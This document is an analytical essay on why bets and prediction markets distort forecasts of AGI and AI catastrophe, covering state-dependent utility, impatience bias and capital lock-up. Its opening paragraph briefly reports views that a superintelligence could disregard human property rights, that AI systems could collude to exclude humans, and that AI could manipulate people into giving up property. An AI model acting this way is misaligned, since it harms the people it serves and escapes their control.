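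Others think it naive to expect human property rights to survive at all. They point out that ownership depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and that a superintelligence would have more power than any court or government. Several AI systems might agree to respect one another's property without including humans. Even an AI that followed the letter of the law could talk people into signing their property away.

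Defenders reply that future AI systems may follow the written instructions of their developers, who are rich, live under existing laws and have good reason to preserve their wealth and those laws. They add that respect for property helps even unequal parties avoid destructive conflict, so AIs that took everything from humans might weaken a convention they need among themselves. These are reasons to take seriously the possibility that property rights will last, but they are weak support for a long-term contract. One defender still gave a probability of more than 90 percent to outcomes in which a superintelligence would not care about property rights.

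Gooen expected money to remain quite valuable after AGI arrives. A person with a millionth of humanity's resources might get a millionth of everything future AI produces, and might live to enjoy it for a very long time. Gooen also noted that not everyone has to agree, because people who expect money to become useless could sell their claims beforehand to people who expect it to stay useful. Such sales might persuade sceptics to take part, but the buyers would still have to decide how much a claim is worth under each answer.

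None of these arguments settles the value of money, but honest reporting depends less on its average value than on how much that value differs between the two answers. Suppose two forecasters both see a 60 percent chance that AI's wealth will be shared widely enough to make everyone comfortable. Both also think money will be worth a fifth as much under sharing as in an unequal world that keeps property rights. The first expects such an unequal world if sharing fails, and does best to report 23 percent. The second thinks that half of the "no" cases end in extinction, and does best to report 37.5 percent. Their reports differ only because they disagree about what happens if sharing fails, but a sponsor might conclude that they disagree about how likely sharing is.

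Questions that resolve before advanced AI can have the same problem. Some people have proposed that those who fear extinction should bet on protective policies, such as a ban on new data centres before 2030. If the ban passes, they expect to live longer and have more use for the winnings. Suppose someone gives the ban a 10 percent chance and thinks money will be twice as useful to them if it passes. They should be willing to pay up to 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the ban passes. The bet may be sensible for them, but the price would overstate how likely they think the ban is.

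Even the direction of the bias can be unclear. Someone who wants money to reduce the danger might value it most if the ban narrowly fails, because more campaigning could still succeed, and less if the ban passes and the danger is largely over.

### Why bets alone cannot reveal beliefs

If a sponsor knew how much a forecaster valued money under each answer, it could correct the report. If money is worth a tenth as much under yes as under no, a report of 9 percent becomes 50 percent. But the corrected figure is 33 percent if money is worth a fifth as much, and 67 percent if it is worth a twentieth. Hardly anyone could estimate the value of money after AGI that precisely.

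More bets do not solve the problem. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a paralysed man who may recover within a year. Money would be worth more to his wife if he recovered and could enjoy it with her. Suppose she is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she believes he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. If it is worth nine times as much to her after a recovery, she believes the chance is only 50 percent.

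The proof works for any set of outcomes. The expected value of a bet is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the value of the payoff in it. Doubling an outcome's probability and halving the value of money in it leaves that product unchanged. Any two beliefs that give every outcome some chance can therefore lead to the same choices in every possible bet, if the value of money in each outcome differs to compensate. Even a complete record of a person's bets cannot distinguish the two beliefs without an assumption about what money is worth to that person in each outcome.

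Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 9 percent and values money equally under both answers will accept the same bets as someone who believes it is 50 percent and values money a tenth as much under extinction. Some economists have challenged people who fear AI to back their fears with bets, but refusing to bet on extinction is weak evidence that the fear is insincere.

Economists have known about this difficulty for decades. Tsakas (2022) reports in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that Leonard Savage admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but was "willing to live with it" for the time being. Some early theorists did not consider it a problem, because assuming that winnings are worth the same under every answer still predicts how people will bet. Tsakas replies that an investor who asks an expert about house prices wants to know what the expert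 believes, not whether the expert will buy a house. A foundation deciding which safety research to fund also needs to know what forecasters believe.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints a 1988 analysis by Kadane and Robert Winkler of three ways to elicit a probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. It includes experts with other stakes in the event, such as a business that will do well only if the event happens. If each extra dollar is worth the same however rich the expert is, all three methods give the expert's true probability. If the value of a dollar changes with wealth but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still give the true probability, while scoring rules and promissory notes do so only as the payments become very small. If the value of a dollar changes with wealth and the expert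 has other stakes, all three methods can give a wrong answer.

Deferred questions usually fall into that last case, because advanced AI could change the forecaster's whole life. Organisers often pay in chances to win a fixed prize so that a forecaster's attitude to risk does not affect the report. But a forecaster who would enjoy the prize a tenth as much if the answer is yes would also value a lottery ticket for it a tenth as much in that case, so the formula for r applies unchanged.

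Edi Karni and Zvi Safra published *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* in 1996. Three years later, Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* described an experiment that could recover beliefs even when the value of money depends on the outcome. Tsakas explains that the method assumes satisfaction has an upper limit, and that its estimate gets closer to the true belief as the payments grow. It therefore requires either very large payments or hypothetical ones, and no payment would work for an outcome in which the recipient is dead.

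Jaffray and Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (1999) offers two procedures for people whose other wealth depends on the outcome in a way the sponsor cannot see. The first also relies on an upper limit to satisfaction. The second works out the person's other wealth from their choices, then elicits the probability. It might suit an employee whose shares in an AI company will rise sharply under one answer. Tsakas objects that it does not cover people who care about the outcome itself, as the wife does.

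Tsakas' own solution is to ask about a proxy instead. Suppose the husband has a 50 percent chance of getting an experimental drug rather than a placebo, and his wife is not told which. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he took. A bet on drug or placebo that counts only if he recovers will therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he took the drug, given that he recovered. A second bet that counts only if he stays paralysed will reveal how likely she thinks it is in that case.

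Suppose these bets show that she gives the drug a 75 percent chance if he recovers and a 43.75 percent chance if he does not. Her overall chance of recovery, x, must make the two figures average out to the known 50 percent:

0.75x + 0.4375(1 − x) = 0.50.

So x is 20 percent. If he recovers, there is a 25 percent chance that he took the placebo, so she believes he has a 0.20 × 0.25 / 0.50, or 10 percent, chance of recovering on the placebo. She would have believed the same without the trial. We can work this out without knowing how much money is worth to her in either case.

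A proxy need not affect the outcome. Tsakas suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50 percent chance the doctor is a charlatan who guesses at random. For the question about shared wealth, a sponsor could show forecasters a prediction that came from either a well-informed panel or a coin toss and later pay them for judging which it was.

The method needs a proxy closely related to the answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 52 percent chance that the prediction came from the panel if wealth is shared and a 49 percent chance if it is not. The calculation gives a 33 percent chance of sharing. If the second figure were 48 percent, the result would be 50 percent. People can rarely judge such conditional probabilities to within one percentage point. The forecaster must also expect to be paid under both answers, so the method cannot reveal a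 belief about extinction.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) argues that choices can reveal a person's beliefs when the value of winnings depends on the outcome, even if the person cannot influence that outcome. Such influence was usually thought necessary. In practice, it is still difficult to find a reward for deferred questions that has some value under every answer. Paying people before the outcome is one way to try, but the payment then has to depend on something other than the final answer.

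## How impatience distorts forecasts of when something will happen

A reward can also be worth more under one answer because it comes sooner. If the event is unscheduled, like the eruption in the earlier example, the reward for "yes" can be paid as soon as it happens, but the reward for "no" is paid only at the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann calculate how much an impatient forecaster should therefore overstate the chance of an early event, and test whether real forecasters do so.

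### A best-of-three match

In their simplest example, Alice and Bob play a match that goes to the first player to win two games, and Alice has won the first. A forecaster states the probability that Alice will win the match, and the organiser pays the forecaster according to the Brier score as soon as the match ends. The match ends after the second game if Alice wins it, and after the third if she doesn't.

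Let p be the probability that Alice wins the match and a the probability that she wins it in the second game. A payment after the second game is worth 1 + r times as much to the forecaster as the same payment after the third. The forecaster therefore chooses the report q that minimises

(p + a·r)(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

and the best report is

q = (p + a·r) / (1 + a·r).

If the players are evenly matched, a is 50 percent and p is 75 percent. With r at 20 percent, the best report is 77.3 percent. The best report equals the honest forecast, p, only if the forecaster is perfectly patient or Alice cannot win early.

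The direction of the bias depends on which answer can come early. If the question is whether Bob will win, the honest probability is 25 percent, but an impatient forecaster does best by reporting 22.7 percent, because Bob can lose early but cannot win early. When both answers can come early, the bias could go either way. For example, a candidate to succeed a company's chief executive might get the job at any moment, but might also die or be passed over.

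### Forecasting the date itself

Forecasters answer a timing question with a curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the event has happened by time t. One common way to score the curve is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up a Brier score for every date up to the deadline. Each date's Brier score is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. The organiser can calculate the full score on the day the event happens, because the outcome for every later date is then known to be 1.

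Suppose the organiser pays at that moment, T, or at the deadline if the event has not happened by then, and the forecaster discounts the payment by the factor e^(−rT). Hoga and Lehmann prove that the best report is

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−rT)].

The top of the fraction is the average discount factor if the event happens by time t, and the bottom is the average over all possible dates. Earlier payments lose less value, so the fraction is never below 1 and the reported curve never lies below the honest one. The proof works for any discounting in which later rewards are never worth more than earlier ones. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each date by that date's discount factor, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. A forecaster with unlimited impatience would put all the probability on the earliest possible date.

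For an AI example, take a forecaster who is sure that advanced AI will arrive within 20 years and thinks every moment in that period equally likely. The honest probability for the first five years is 25 percent. With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the best report is

(1 − e^(−0.5)) / (1 − e^(−2)) = 0.393 / 0.865,

or about 45 percent.

| Yearly discount rate | Best report for the first 5 years | Best report for the first 10 years | Reported median arrival |
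|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 years |
| 3% | 30.9% | 57.4% | 8.5 years |
| 10% | 45.5% | 73.1% | 5.7 years |
| 30% | 77.9% | 95.3% | 2.3 years |

### What forecasters did on Metaculus

At least one skilled forecaster has admitted to thinking this way. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a comment by yagudin, who ranked in the top 1 percent on the platform CSET-Foretell. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. Yagudin wrote that a "yes" would earn a lot of points, while the question could resolve "no" only in about five years, by which time "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

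To find out how common such behaviour is, Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand, based on their resolution criteria. Metaculus awards points soon after its moderators determine the answer. For 775 questions, the answer was due on a scheduled date. Another 798 could resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the deadline, 197 had the opposite pattern, and 235 were ambiguous.

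Nobody can observe what forecasters really believed, so the study compares their forecasts with how often the events happened. Scheduled events with a 25 percent forecast happened 23.2 percent of the time, while unscheduled events with the same forecast happened 17.1 percent of the time.

The two groups of questions differ in other ways, however. Elections account for a quarter of the forecasts on scheduled events but under 3 percent of those on unscheduled ones, while technology is three times as common among the unscheduled. Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels to estimate how likely each question was to be unscheduled, and gave extra weight to questions whose topics were unusual for their group. Different people may also choose different questions, so they compared each person's forecasts on the two types of event, using the 202 forecasters who had made at least 80 forecasts on at least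 40 events of each type.

Neither adjustment changed the result much. For events that happen 30 percent of the time, forecasts averaged 32.9 percent when the events were scheduled and 36.4 percent when they were unscheduled. For events that happen 70 percent of the time, the figures were about 70 and 79 percent. The gap was small for unlikely events. For events that happen 10 percent of the time, the fitted lines give 14 and 15 percent. The estimates for very likely events are rough, since the fitted line gives an impossible forecast of 100.4 percent for unscheduled events that happen 90 percent of the time.

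*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) leaves out 35 questions that had already resolved although their deadlines were still in the future. When Metaculus supplied the data in August 2024, a question about whether something would happen before 2030 could have resolved only if the event had already happened, so all 35 answers were "yes". Including them raised the observed frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points at any given forecast, which would have hidden part of the overestimate. The same problem affects anyone who checks old forecasts of AI milestones. The milestones that have resolved ahead of their deadlines are the ones that came early, so even perfect forecasters will seem to have underestimated progress.

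### Is impatience the cause?

A faulty scoring rule can produce the same pattern among perfectly patient people. Sempere and Lawsen describe a rule on the site Good Judgment Open that averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time until the question resolved. Imagine an event that has a 10 percent chance of happening after two weeks, with the question otherwise staying open for a year. If the event happens, those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. The best report during the first two weeks is

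0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 2/52),

or 74 percent.

Metaculus avoids this fault by counting the days between a question's early resolution and its scheduled closing date as zeros in the average, according to its *Scores FAQ*. That corrects the weighting, but forecasters still get their points sooner after an early "yes". For questions closing before May 2022, Metaculus also gave 50 percent more points if the question did not resolve early. This bonus favoured "no" on unscheduled questions, so it cannot explain forecasts that were too high and may have reduced the overestimate.

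Impatience alone does not easily explain the size of the gap. The median forecast in the study had a horizon of only 118 days, and the great majority had horizons of less than a year. If a "yes" is scored six months sooner than a "no", someone who believes 70 percent and has a discount rate of 10 percent a year should report about 71 percent. A report of 79 percent would require a rate of more than 90 percent a year. People may be that impatient about points on a website. But Hoga and Lehmann expect forecasters to distort their reports less than self-interest recommends, because most people like to be honest and some do not know how the scoring works. In that case, the discount rate must be even higher, or something else contributes to the gap.

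One possibility is base-rate neglect, judging an event too much by how plausible it sounds and too little by how often such events happen. Charles Dillon, in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found similar overestimates on PredictionBook, a hobby site without prizes or user rankings, where forecasters have little reason to want an early result. According to his fitted lines, events forecast at 70 percent happened about 64 percent of the time when the question resolved within a year, and 49 percent when it took more than five years.

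Impatience could also produce an error that grows with the length of the wait. But part of the growth Dillon found may be an artefact of grouping forecasts by how long the questions actually took to resolve. This grouping, which Hoga and Lehmann warn against, puts events that came sooner than expected in the short group and leaves the long group with more events that came late or never happened.

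Crowds can also overestimate how likely an event is when the wait is short. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. Half of these markets were due to close within 24 days. The markets resolved "yes" 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The traders seem to have trusted people's stated plans too much. A forecaster who relies on a developer's target date for advanced AI could make the same mistake.

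Hoga and Lehmann argue against the cognitive bias explanation using questions that can resolve early only if the event doesn't happen. For example, Germany could be knocked out of the 2018 World Cup early but could win it only in the final. A tendency to overestimate whatever a question asks about would make forecasts of a German win too high, while impatience would make them too low. On the 197 questions of this type, forecasts were on average lower than on scheduled questions about equally likely events.

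This is evidence against simple base-rate neglect, although the pattern was less clear than in the main comparison. There were too few questions for the full analysis, and most were about competitions. A different cognitive bias, underestimating how long things stay as they are, would produce the same result, because people with that bias would expect both the eruption and Germany's elimination too soon.

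A repeat of the analysis used only one forecast per person on each question. For events that happen 70 percent of the time, the fitted lines for unscheduled and scheduled events are about 8 points apart using each person's first forecast, and under 6 points apart using the last. Impatience would make the gap larger for earlier forecasts, but so would any error that grows the further ahead people forecast.

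Hoga and Lehmann suggest a controlled experiment. Researchers could give everyone the same questions, but pay one randomly chosen group as soon as an event happens and the other only at the deadline. A cognitive bias should affect both groups equally.

### When winnings also lose value after AI arrives

On questions about advanced AI, impatience often pushes forecasts in the opposite direction from the bias described in the previous section. If a question resolves "yes" early, the forecaster is paid sooner, but money may matter less once advanced AI has arrived.

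Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly five years or not to arrive within twenty. The organiser pays in year five if it arrives and in year twenty otherwise. Let v be the value of a dollar after AI arrives relative to a dollar in year twenty without AI, before discounting for the wait. The "yes" payment comes 15 years sooner, so the forecaster does best by reporting the believed odds multiplied by v × e^(15r). The probability the forecaster believes is 50 percent throughout this table.

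| Value of a dollar after AI arrives | Best report at a 3% discount rate | Best report at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 61% | 82% |
| Half as much | 44% | 69% |
| A tenth as much | 14% | 31% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |

If money is worth half as much after AI arrives, a fairly patient forecaster understates the probability and an impatient one overstates it. At a 10 percent discount rate, the effects of impatience and of money losing value cancel when it keeps 22 percent of its value, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 50 percent happens to report 50 percent.

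When a question asks only whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2040, every answer pays after it has arrived. If money will be worth equally little on both dates, its falling value favors neither answer, and only impatience distorts the forecast. If the question also allows "not before the deadline", a forecaster may therefore report too low a total chance of arrival while still putting too much of that chance in the early years.

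### Four remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways of dealing with impatience and find drawbacks in each. A sponsor could make the reward grow at the forecaster's discount rate, so that waiting doesn't make it worth less to the forecaster. At 10 percent a year, a $10,000 prize would have to grow to about $74,000 in 20 years. An investment fund might provide some of that growth, but the sponsor would have to know the discount rate, which differs from person to person. In the 20-year example, if the prize grows at 10 percent but the forecaster's discount rate is 5 percent, the forecaster's best report for the first five years is 17 percent, while the honest report is 25 percent.

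For most purposes, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to pay on a fixed date. A sponsor might ask whether advanced AI will have arrived by 1 January 2031, and pay nobody before that day even if it arrives in 2028. Forecasters then wait equally long to be paid for either answer, so impatience doesn't favor one over the other. Several such questions with different dates would give a rough curve for the time of arrival.

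The sponsor could also ask for the whole curve and score only the part up to the fixed date, since by then the sponsor will know whether the event had happened by each earlier date. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) covers scoring when some events have not yet happened. Lehmann likewise recommends collecting a separate probability for each year. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. Without extra assumptions, researchers cannot properly assess those forecasts until 2038, but with yearly figures they could have checked the first part much sooner.

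However, a fixed payment date removes only the effect of impatience. In the fifty-fifty example, if money is worth a tenth as much after AI arrives, a forecaster with a 10 percent discount rate reports 31 percent when the organiser pays on arrival. If the organiser instead pays everyone in year twenty, the report falls to 9 percent. The fixed date makes this forecast worse because impatience was partly offsetting the bias caused by money losing value. Fixed dates should work better when they are only a year or two away, provided that forecasters expect money to keep most of its value for a while after AI arrives. Even then, the sponsor cannot delay informal rewards, such as the credit a public figure would get in 2028 for correctly predicting that advanced AI would arrive that year.

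Offering no reward would remove the sponsor's part in the problem, but it would also leave careful work unpaid. It might not remove the overestimates, given that most of the Metaculus forecasts in the study earned only points and PredictionBook did not even have rankings.

The last option is to correct forecasts afterwards, which requires a good estimate of the distortion. Hoga and Lehmann do not expect the effect they measured to be the same size elsewhere. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data from more experienced users, but applying it to the other half still left forecasts more than a year ahead poorly calibrated. A correction that Chen and colleagues learned from earlier Manifold markets improved later forecasts of personal goals by only 1.5 percent, mainly because the prices did not separate successes from failures well.

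A correction for the arrival of advanced AI would depend almost entirely on the assumed discount rate. In July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A steady arrival rate of about 16 percent a year would give the same median. When the believed rate is steady and the deadline is far away, the theorem implies that a forecaster's best report is the believed rate plus the discount rate. If forecasters discount at 3 percent a year and report whatever serves them best, they actually believe the rate is about 13 percent a year, which gives a median in late 2031. If they discount at 10 percent, they believe it is about 6 percent, which gives a median around the end of 2037. Their actual distortion may be much smaller, but a sponsor cannot work it out from the published forecast.

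## Money locked in a prediction market for years

Forecasters in a tournament give up time, but traders in a prediction market must also put up money and leave it there until the question settles. In 2018 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer with long experience of sports betting, listed five conditions for a thriving market. The question must be well defined, settle quickly, and be likely to settle at all. Traders must not have to fear that the other side has inside information. The market also needs someone who will lose money, whether a gambler, a business insuring itself, a person who is wrong, or a sponsor who wants the forecast.

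Deferred questions are poorly suited to prediction markets because they take a long time to resolve and may never resolve. Mowshowitz observed that people usually bet about ten times as much on a single game as on how many games the same team will win all season, even though the season bet gives a well-informed gambler more to work with. Mowshowitz thinks markets should settle within days or a few weeks unless trading is heavy enough that people can sell whenever they like.

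Mowshowitz wants bets to be likely to settle because of a baseball bet he used to make, on whether the day's home teams would together outscore the away teams. If rain stopped one game, the bookmaker cancelled every bet, even those already certain to win. Mowshowitz got the money back within a day and kept betting, but only at very favourable odds. A market on a deferred question might hold the money for ten years and then cancel the bets.

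In the 2019 discussion of Gooen's proposal to judge forecasts after AGI, a commenter thought these two failures would be crippling. The commenter could imagine a subsidised market supporting twelve semi-professional traders if it had no settlement problems and everyone expected AGI soon, but doubted that a market with those problems could get serious work from even six. Gooen agreed that the idea would work poorly in a traditional market, but was less sure that it would in tournaments or in markets with large subsidies and invested stakes.

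### Prices that nobody corrects

Take a contract that settles in exactly ten years, and a trader who believes "yes" has a 3 percent chance. The trader could instead earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, which turns $1 into $1.63 over the ten years. To bet against "yes" at a price of c, the trader buys a "no" contract for 1 − c, which pays an average of 97 cents. That beats the other investment only if

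0.97 > 1.63 × (1 − c),

so the trader will not bet until the price of "yes" passes about 40 cents. At 20 cents, the "yes" contract costs nearly seven times what the trader thinks it is worth, but betting against it earns less than 2 percent a year.

In general, if $1 would grow to $R elsewhere by the settlement date, a trader who believes the probability is p buys "yes" at prices below p/R, sells it at prices above 1 − (1 − p)/R, and does nothing in between. This no-trade band is 1 − 1/R wide, whatever the value of p.

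| Years to settlement | Trader who believes 3% does nothing between | Trader who believes 30% does nothing between | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 8 cents | 29 and 33 cents | 5 cents |
| 3 | 3 and 16 cents | 26 and 40 cents | 14 cents |
| 5 | 2 and 24 cents | 24 and 45 cents | 22 cents |
| 10 | 2 and 40 cents | 18 and 57 cents | 39 cents |
| 20 | 1 and 63 cents | 11 and 74 cents | 62 cents |

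The band is wider if the platform might cancel the question. If there is a 50 percent chance that it will cancel the ten-year question and refund the stakes without interest, the trader who gives "yes" a 3 percent chance won't bet on "no" until the price of "yes" passes 57 cents.

To infer traders' beliefs from a price, a reader has to run the calculation backwards. If a ten-year contract stands at 50 cents and nobody wants to trade, the traders could all put the probability as low as 19 percent or as high as 81 percent. At 20 cents, they could put it anywhere from zero to 32 percent. A long-dated price near zero is more informative, because buying "yes" takes little money. At 2 cents, anyone who put the probability above about 3 percent would buy.

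Two people who both plan to hold a contract until it settles have a financial reason to trade only if their probabilities differ by at least 63 percentage points. Together they put up $1, which would have grown to $1.63 in another investment, but the contract pays the winner only $1. Beyond about 14 years, they cannot both expect to beat the other investment even if one is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no". People who do trade such contracts do it for enjoyment, because they hope to resell, or because they ignore the return they give up, and the price reflects their opinions.

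A long wait for resolution usually pulls prices towards 50 percent because the more expensive side of the bet ties up more money, as *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains. When "yes" costs 2 cents, each "no" contract ties up 49 times as much. According to *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, contracts on candidates with no chance in the 2024 US presidential race, such as Hillary Clinton, could rise to 4 or 5 cents because betting against them paid no more than a savings account.

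*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) measured the effect on Polymarket, which for most of its history paid nothing on locked stakes. For months in 2025, a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did *not* return that year cost about 96 cents. To separate the discount for waiting from real doubt about the outcome, Gebele and Matthes selected markets where one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and did not later reverse sharply. They took the highest of these prices at each length of time before settlement as the price of a nearly certain dollar.

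By this measure, traders wanted an average return of 3 to 7 percent a year, depending on how strictly the study defined "highest". Favourites won more often than their prices implied, and this gap grew by about 6 percentage points for each extra year until settlement. Adjusting the prices for the cost of waiting removed 48 to 88 percent of that growth. The true effect may be smaller. The study counts any doubt left in the "certain" prices as a cost of waiting, and leaving out markets that later reversed makes the remaining favourites look too cheap. Most of the evidence also comes from waits of less than a year. If the same rates held for ten years, a "no" that everybody considered certain would sell for 51 to 74 cents, and "yes" would appear to have a 26 to 49 percent chance.

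Locking up money for years can distort the prices of contracts on AI catastrophe. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) reports that a Manifold market once put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 at 30 percent. With a little over six years to wait, a trader who wanted a return of 6 percent a year would have had no reason to bet against extinction at that price, even if sure that humanity would survive. People who feared extinction had no reason to bet on it either, since they could not have collected their winnings if they were right. The price is therefore poor evidence of what anybody believed.

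### Stakes that earn a return

The platform could invest both sides' stakes in an index fund while traders wait, then give the winner the fund shares. The trader who puts the probability at 3 percent then loses nothing by waiting, if they would have bought the fund anyway. At a "yes" price of 20 cents, they expect to end up with 21 percent more shares than they put in. They will keep selling "yes" until the price reaches 3 cents, and the band disappears.

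But the fund's value must not depend on which answer is correct. Mowshowitz noticed this problem in a market on whether the cryptocurrency Ether would finish the year above $500, where people bet in Ether. A winning "yes" paid out in coins that had become more valuable. Likewise, an index fund might be worth three times as much if advanced AI arrives within ten years as it would be otherwise. Someone who gives AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by then, and values every dollar equally, should pay up to 56 percent of a fund share for "yes". As explained earlier, this bias shrinks if the trader's own wealth would rise along with the fund.

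Platforms have mostly chosen to pay interest in cash. Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, was paying 3.5 percent a year in early December 2026 on both spare cash and open positions. To qualify, customers must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250. The interest depends on the latest market value of a position, so a trader whose contracts fall in price earns less while waiting for them to resolve. The rate can change at any time. It was 4.05 percent when Kalshi introduced the scheme and 3.25 percent in July 2026.

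If Kalshi's 3.5 percent interest compounded on the whole stake for ten years, a trader who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere and gave the event a 3 percent chance would start selling at 16 cents instead of 40, but 16 cents is still about five times the trader's own estimate. In 2024, Interactive Brokers, another US firm that offers event contracts, paid interest at half a percentage point below the US central bank's main rate. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* estimated that a ten-year bet there still needed an edge of about 20 percent over ordinary investments.

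Polymarket's offer is narrower. As of March 2026, the terms in Polymarket's *What are we doing?* offered 4 percent a year on thirteen events, such as US elections and the departure of various national leaders, but none about AI. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* reports that the reward was still limited to a few markets in July. The 40-cent threshold still applies to AI contracts outside the scheme. Gebele and Matthes point out that the scheme could make other prices worse. A trader who holds both "yes" and "no" in an eligible market collects 4 percent at little risk, and may demand a higher return for locking up money elsewhere. Their recent data do not clearly show this happening.

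Manifold started paying 5 percent a year on positions in January but soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest (Manifold, *New financial system*, 2026). It went back to daily interest-free loans against open positions. Users could also borrow at 0.03 percent a day, which one user calculated as 11.57 percent a year.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans can never fully make up for waiting. In its example, a trader who discounts the future by about 1 percent a day bets 100 mana (Manifold's play money) on a fair coin, and the bet settles after a week. The wait costs the trader 6.8 mana without loans and 6.6 mana if Manifold lends back 1 percent of the outstanding stake each day. If Manifold instead pays 1 percent interest a day, the wait costs 0.07 mana.

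Loans work much better over the periods that matter for deferred questions. At 1 percent a day, a trader gets back 63 percent of the stake within 100 days and 97 percent within a year, and repays the loan only at settlement. For a ten-year bet and a 5 percent discount rate, this cuts the cost of waiting from 39 mana per 100 staked to little more than 1. But Manifold limits a user's total loans, normally to the user's net worth. Once traders reach the limit, a loan on a ten-year market reduces what they can borrow for quicker bets. Several users complained about this, including one who had found a return of more than 5 percent on a three-year market but had no mana left to invest.

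A platform can also return part of the stake early. Some Polymarket questions have several possible answers, only one of which can win. A trader who holds "no" on seven of eight answers is certain to win at least six of those bets, so the platform can pay out $6 at once and leave the trader with only a "yes" on the eighth answer. Gebele and Matthes show that this divides the discount among the seven contracts. In the ten-year example, the discount on a nearly certain "no" would fall from 39 cents to less than 6. The design doesn't work for a simple yes-or-no question, but a question about the year in which advanced AI will arrive could use it, with one answer for each year and one for "later".

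Paying interest does not solve several other problems. Suppose a platform pays a full market return but has a 1 percent chance each year of failing and losing its customers' money. Over ten years, that risk alone would keep a trader who thinks "yes" has a 3 percent chance from selling it until its price passes 12 cents. None of the platforms discussed here promises its current rate for ten years, and traders who expect an AI boom may think they can earn much more than 5 percent elsewhere. Interest also does not help if money will be worth less under one answer than the other.

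Cheap contracts can also be overpriced for reasons other than the wait for a payout. For example, gamblers may like long shots. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi and found that low-priced ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. Their data start in 2021, before Kalshi paid interest, so the result does not show how much the interest helped.

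### What people trade now

Most of the money goes to questions that settle soon. In January 2026, according to *Mantic Monday*, sport made up 81 percent of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37 percent of Polymarket's, and a market on how often Elon Musk would post on social media that week had reached $686,000.

Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had drawn $78,000 from 504 traders by June 2026, according to the data site Struct. About $9,000 was available to trade against. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month had drawn $1.82 million. Traders are clearly interested in AI, but they put far more money into the question that would settle within weeks and be decided by a ranking.

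The news site The Information had earlier reported prices of 11 to 15 percent on Kalshi and Polymarket for an OpenAI announcement of AGI during 2026. These contracts depend on what the company announces, which may not match what its systems can do. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a product briefing by welcoming people to the "AGI era". *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that Brockman, when asked about AGI, said "For me personally, I do think we're there". The Polymarket terms require an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative that the company has created AGI. Traders therefore had to judge whether an executive's personal opinion would count, so the contract failed Mowshowitz's first condition.

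The Information reported that traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If those traders had no loans and wanted a return of 5 percent a year, a price of 50 percent could be consistent with almost any moderate belief about the probability. Manifold's loans narrow that range of beliefs, but how far depends on how many of the traders have reached their loan limit.

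### A chain of one-year markets

Another participant in the 2019 discussion suggested replacing the long market with a series of short ones. Each year's contract would settle at the opening price of the next year's contract, and only the last would settle on the actual outcome. Traders would get their money back every year. The participant acknowledged that hardly anyone had tried it.

The commenter who had raised Mowshowitz's conditions objected that the prices in a chain can agree with one another and all be wrong. In a three-year chain where "yes" costs 20 cents every year, a trader who correctly puts the probability at 3 percent spends $80 on 100 "no" contracts. After a year, the next contract also opens at 20 cents, so the trader gets back $80, whereas investing the money at 5 percent would have returned $84. The same happens in the second year. The "no" contracts pay according to the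 real answer only in the third year, with an average payout of $97.

The trader does better by leaving the $80 invested for two years, until it has grown to $88.20, and then buying 110 "no" contracts, which together pay about $107 on average. Anyone who expects the wrong price to last therefore earns more by waiting until the final year to correct it.

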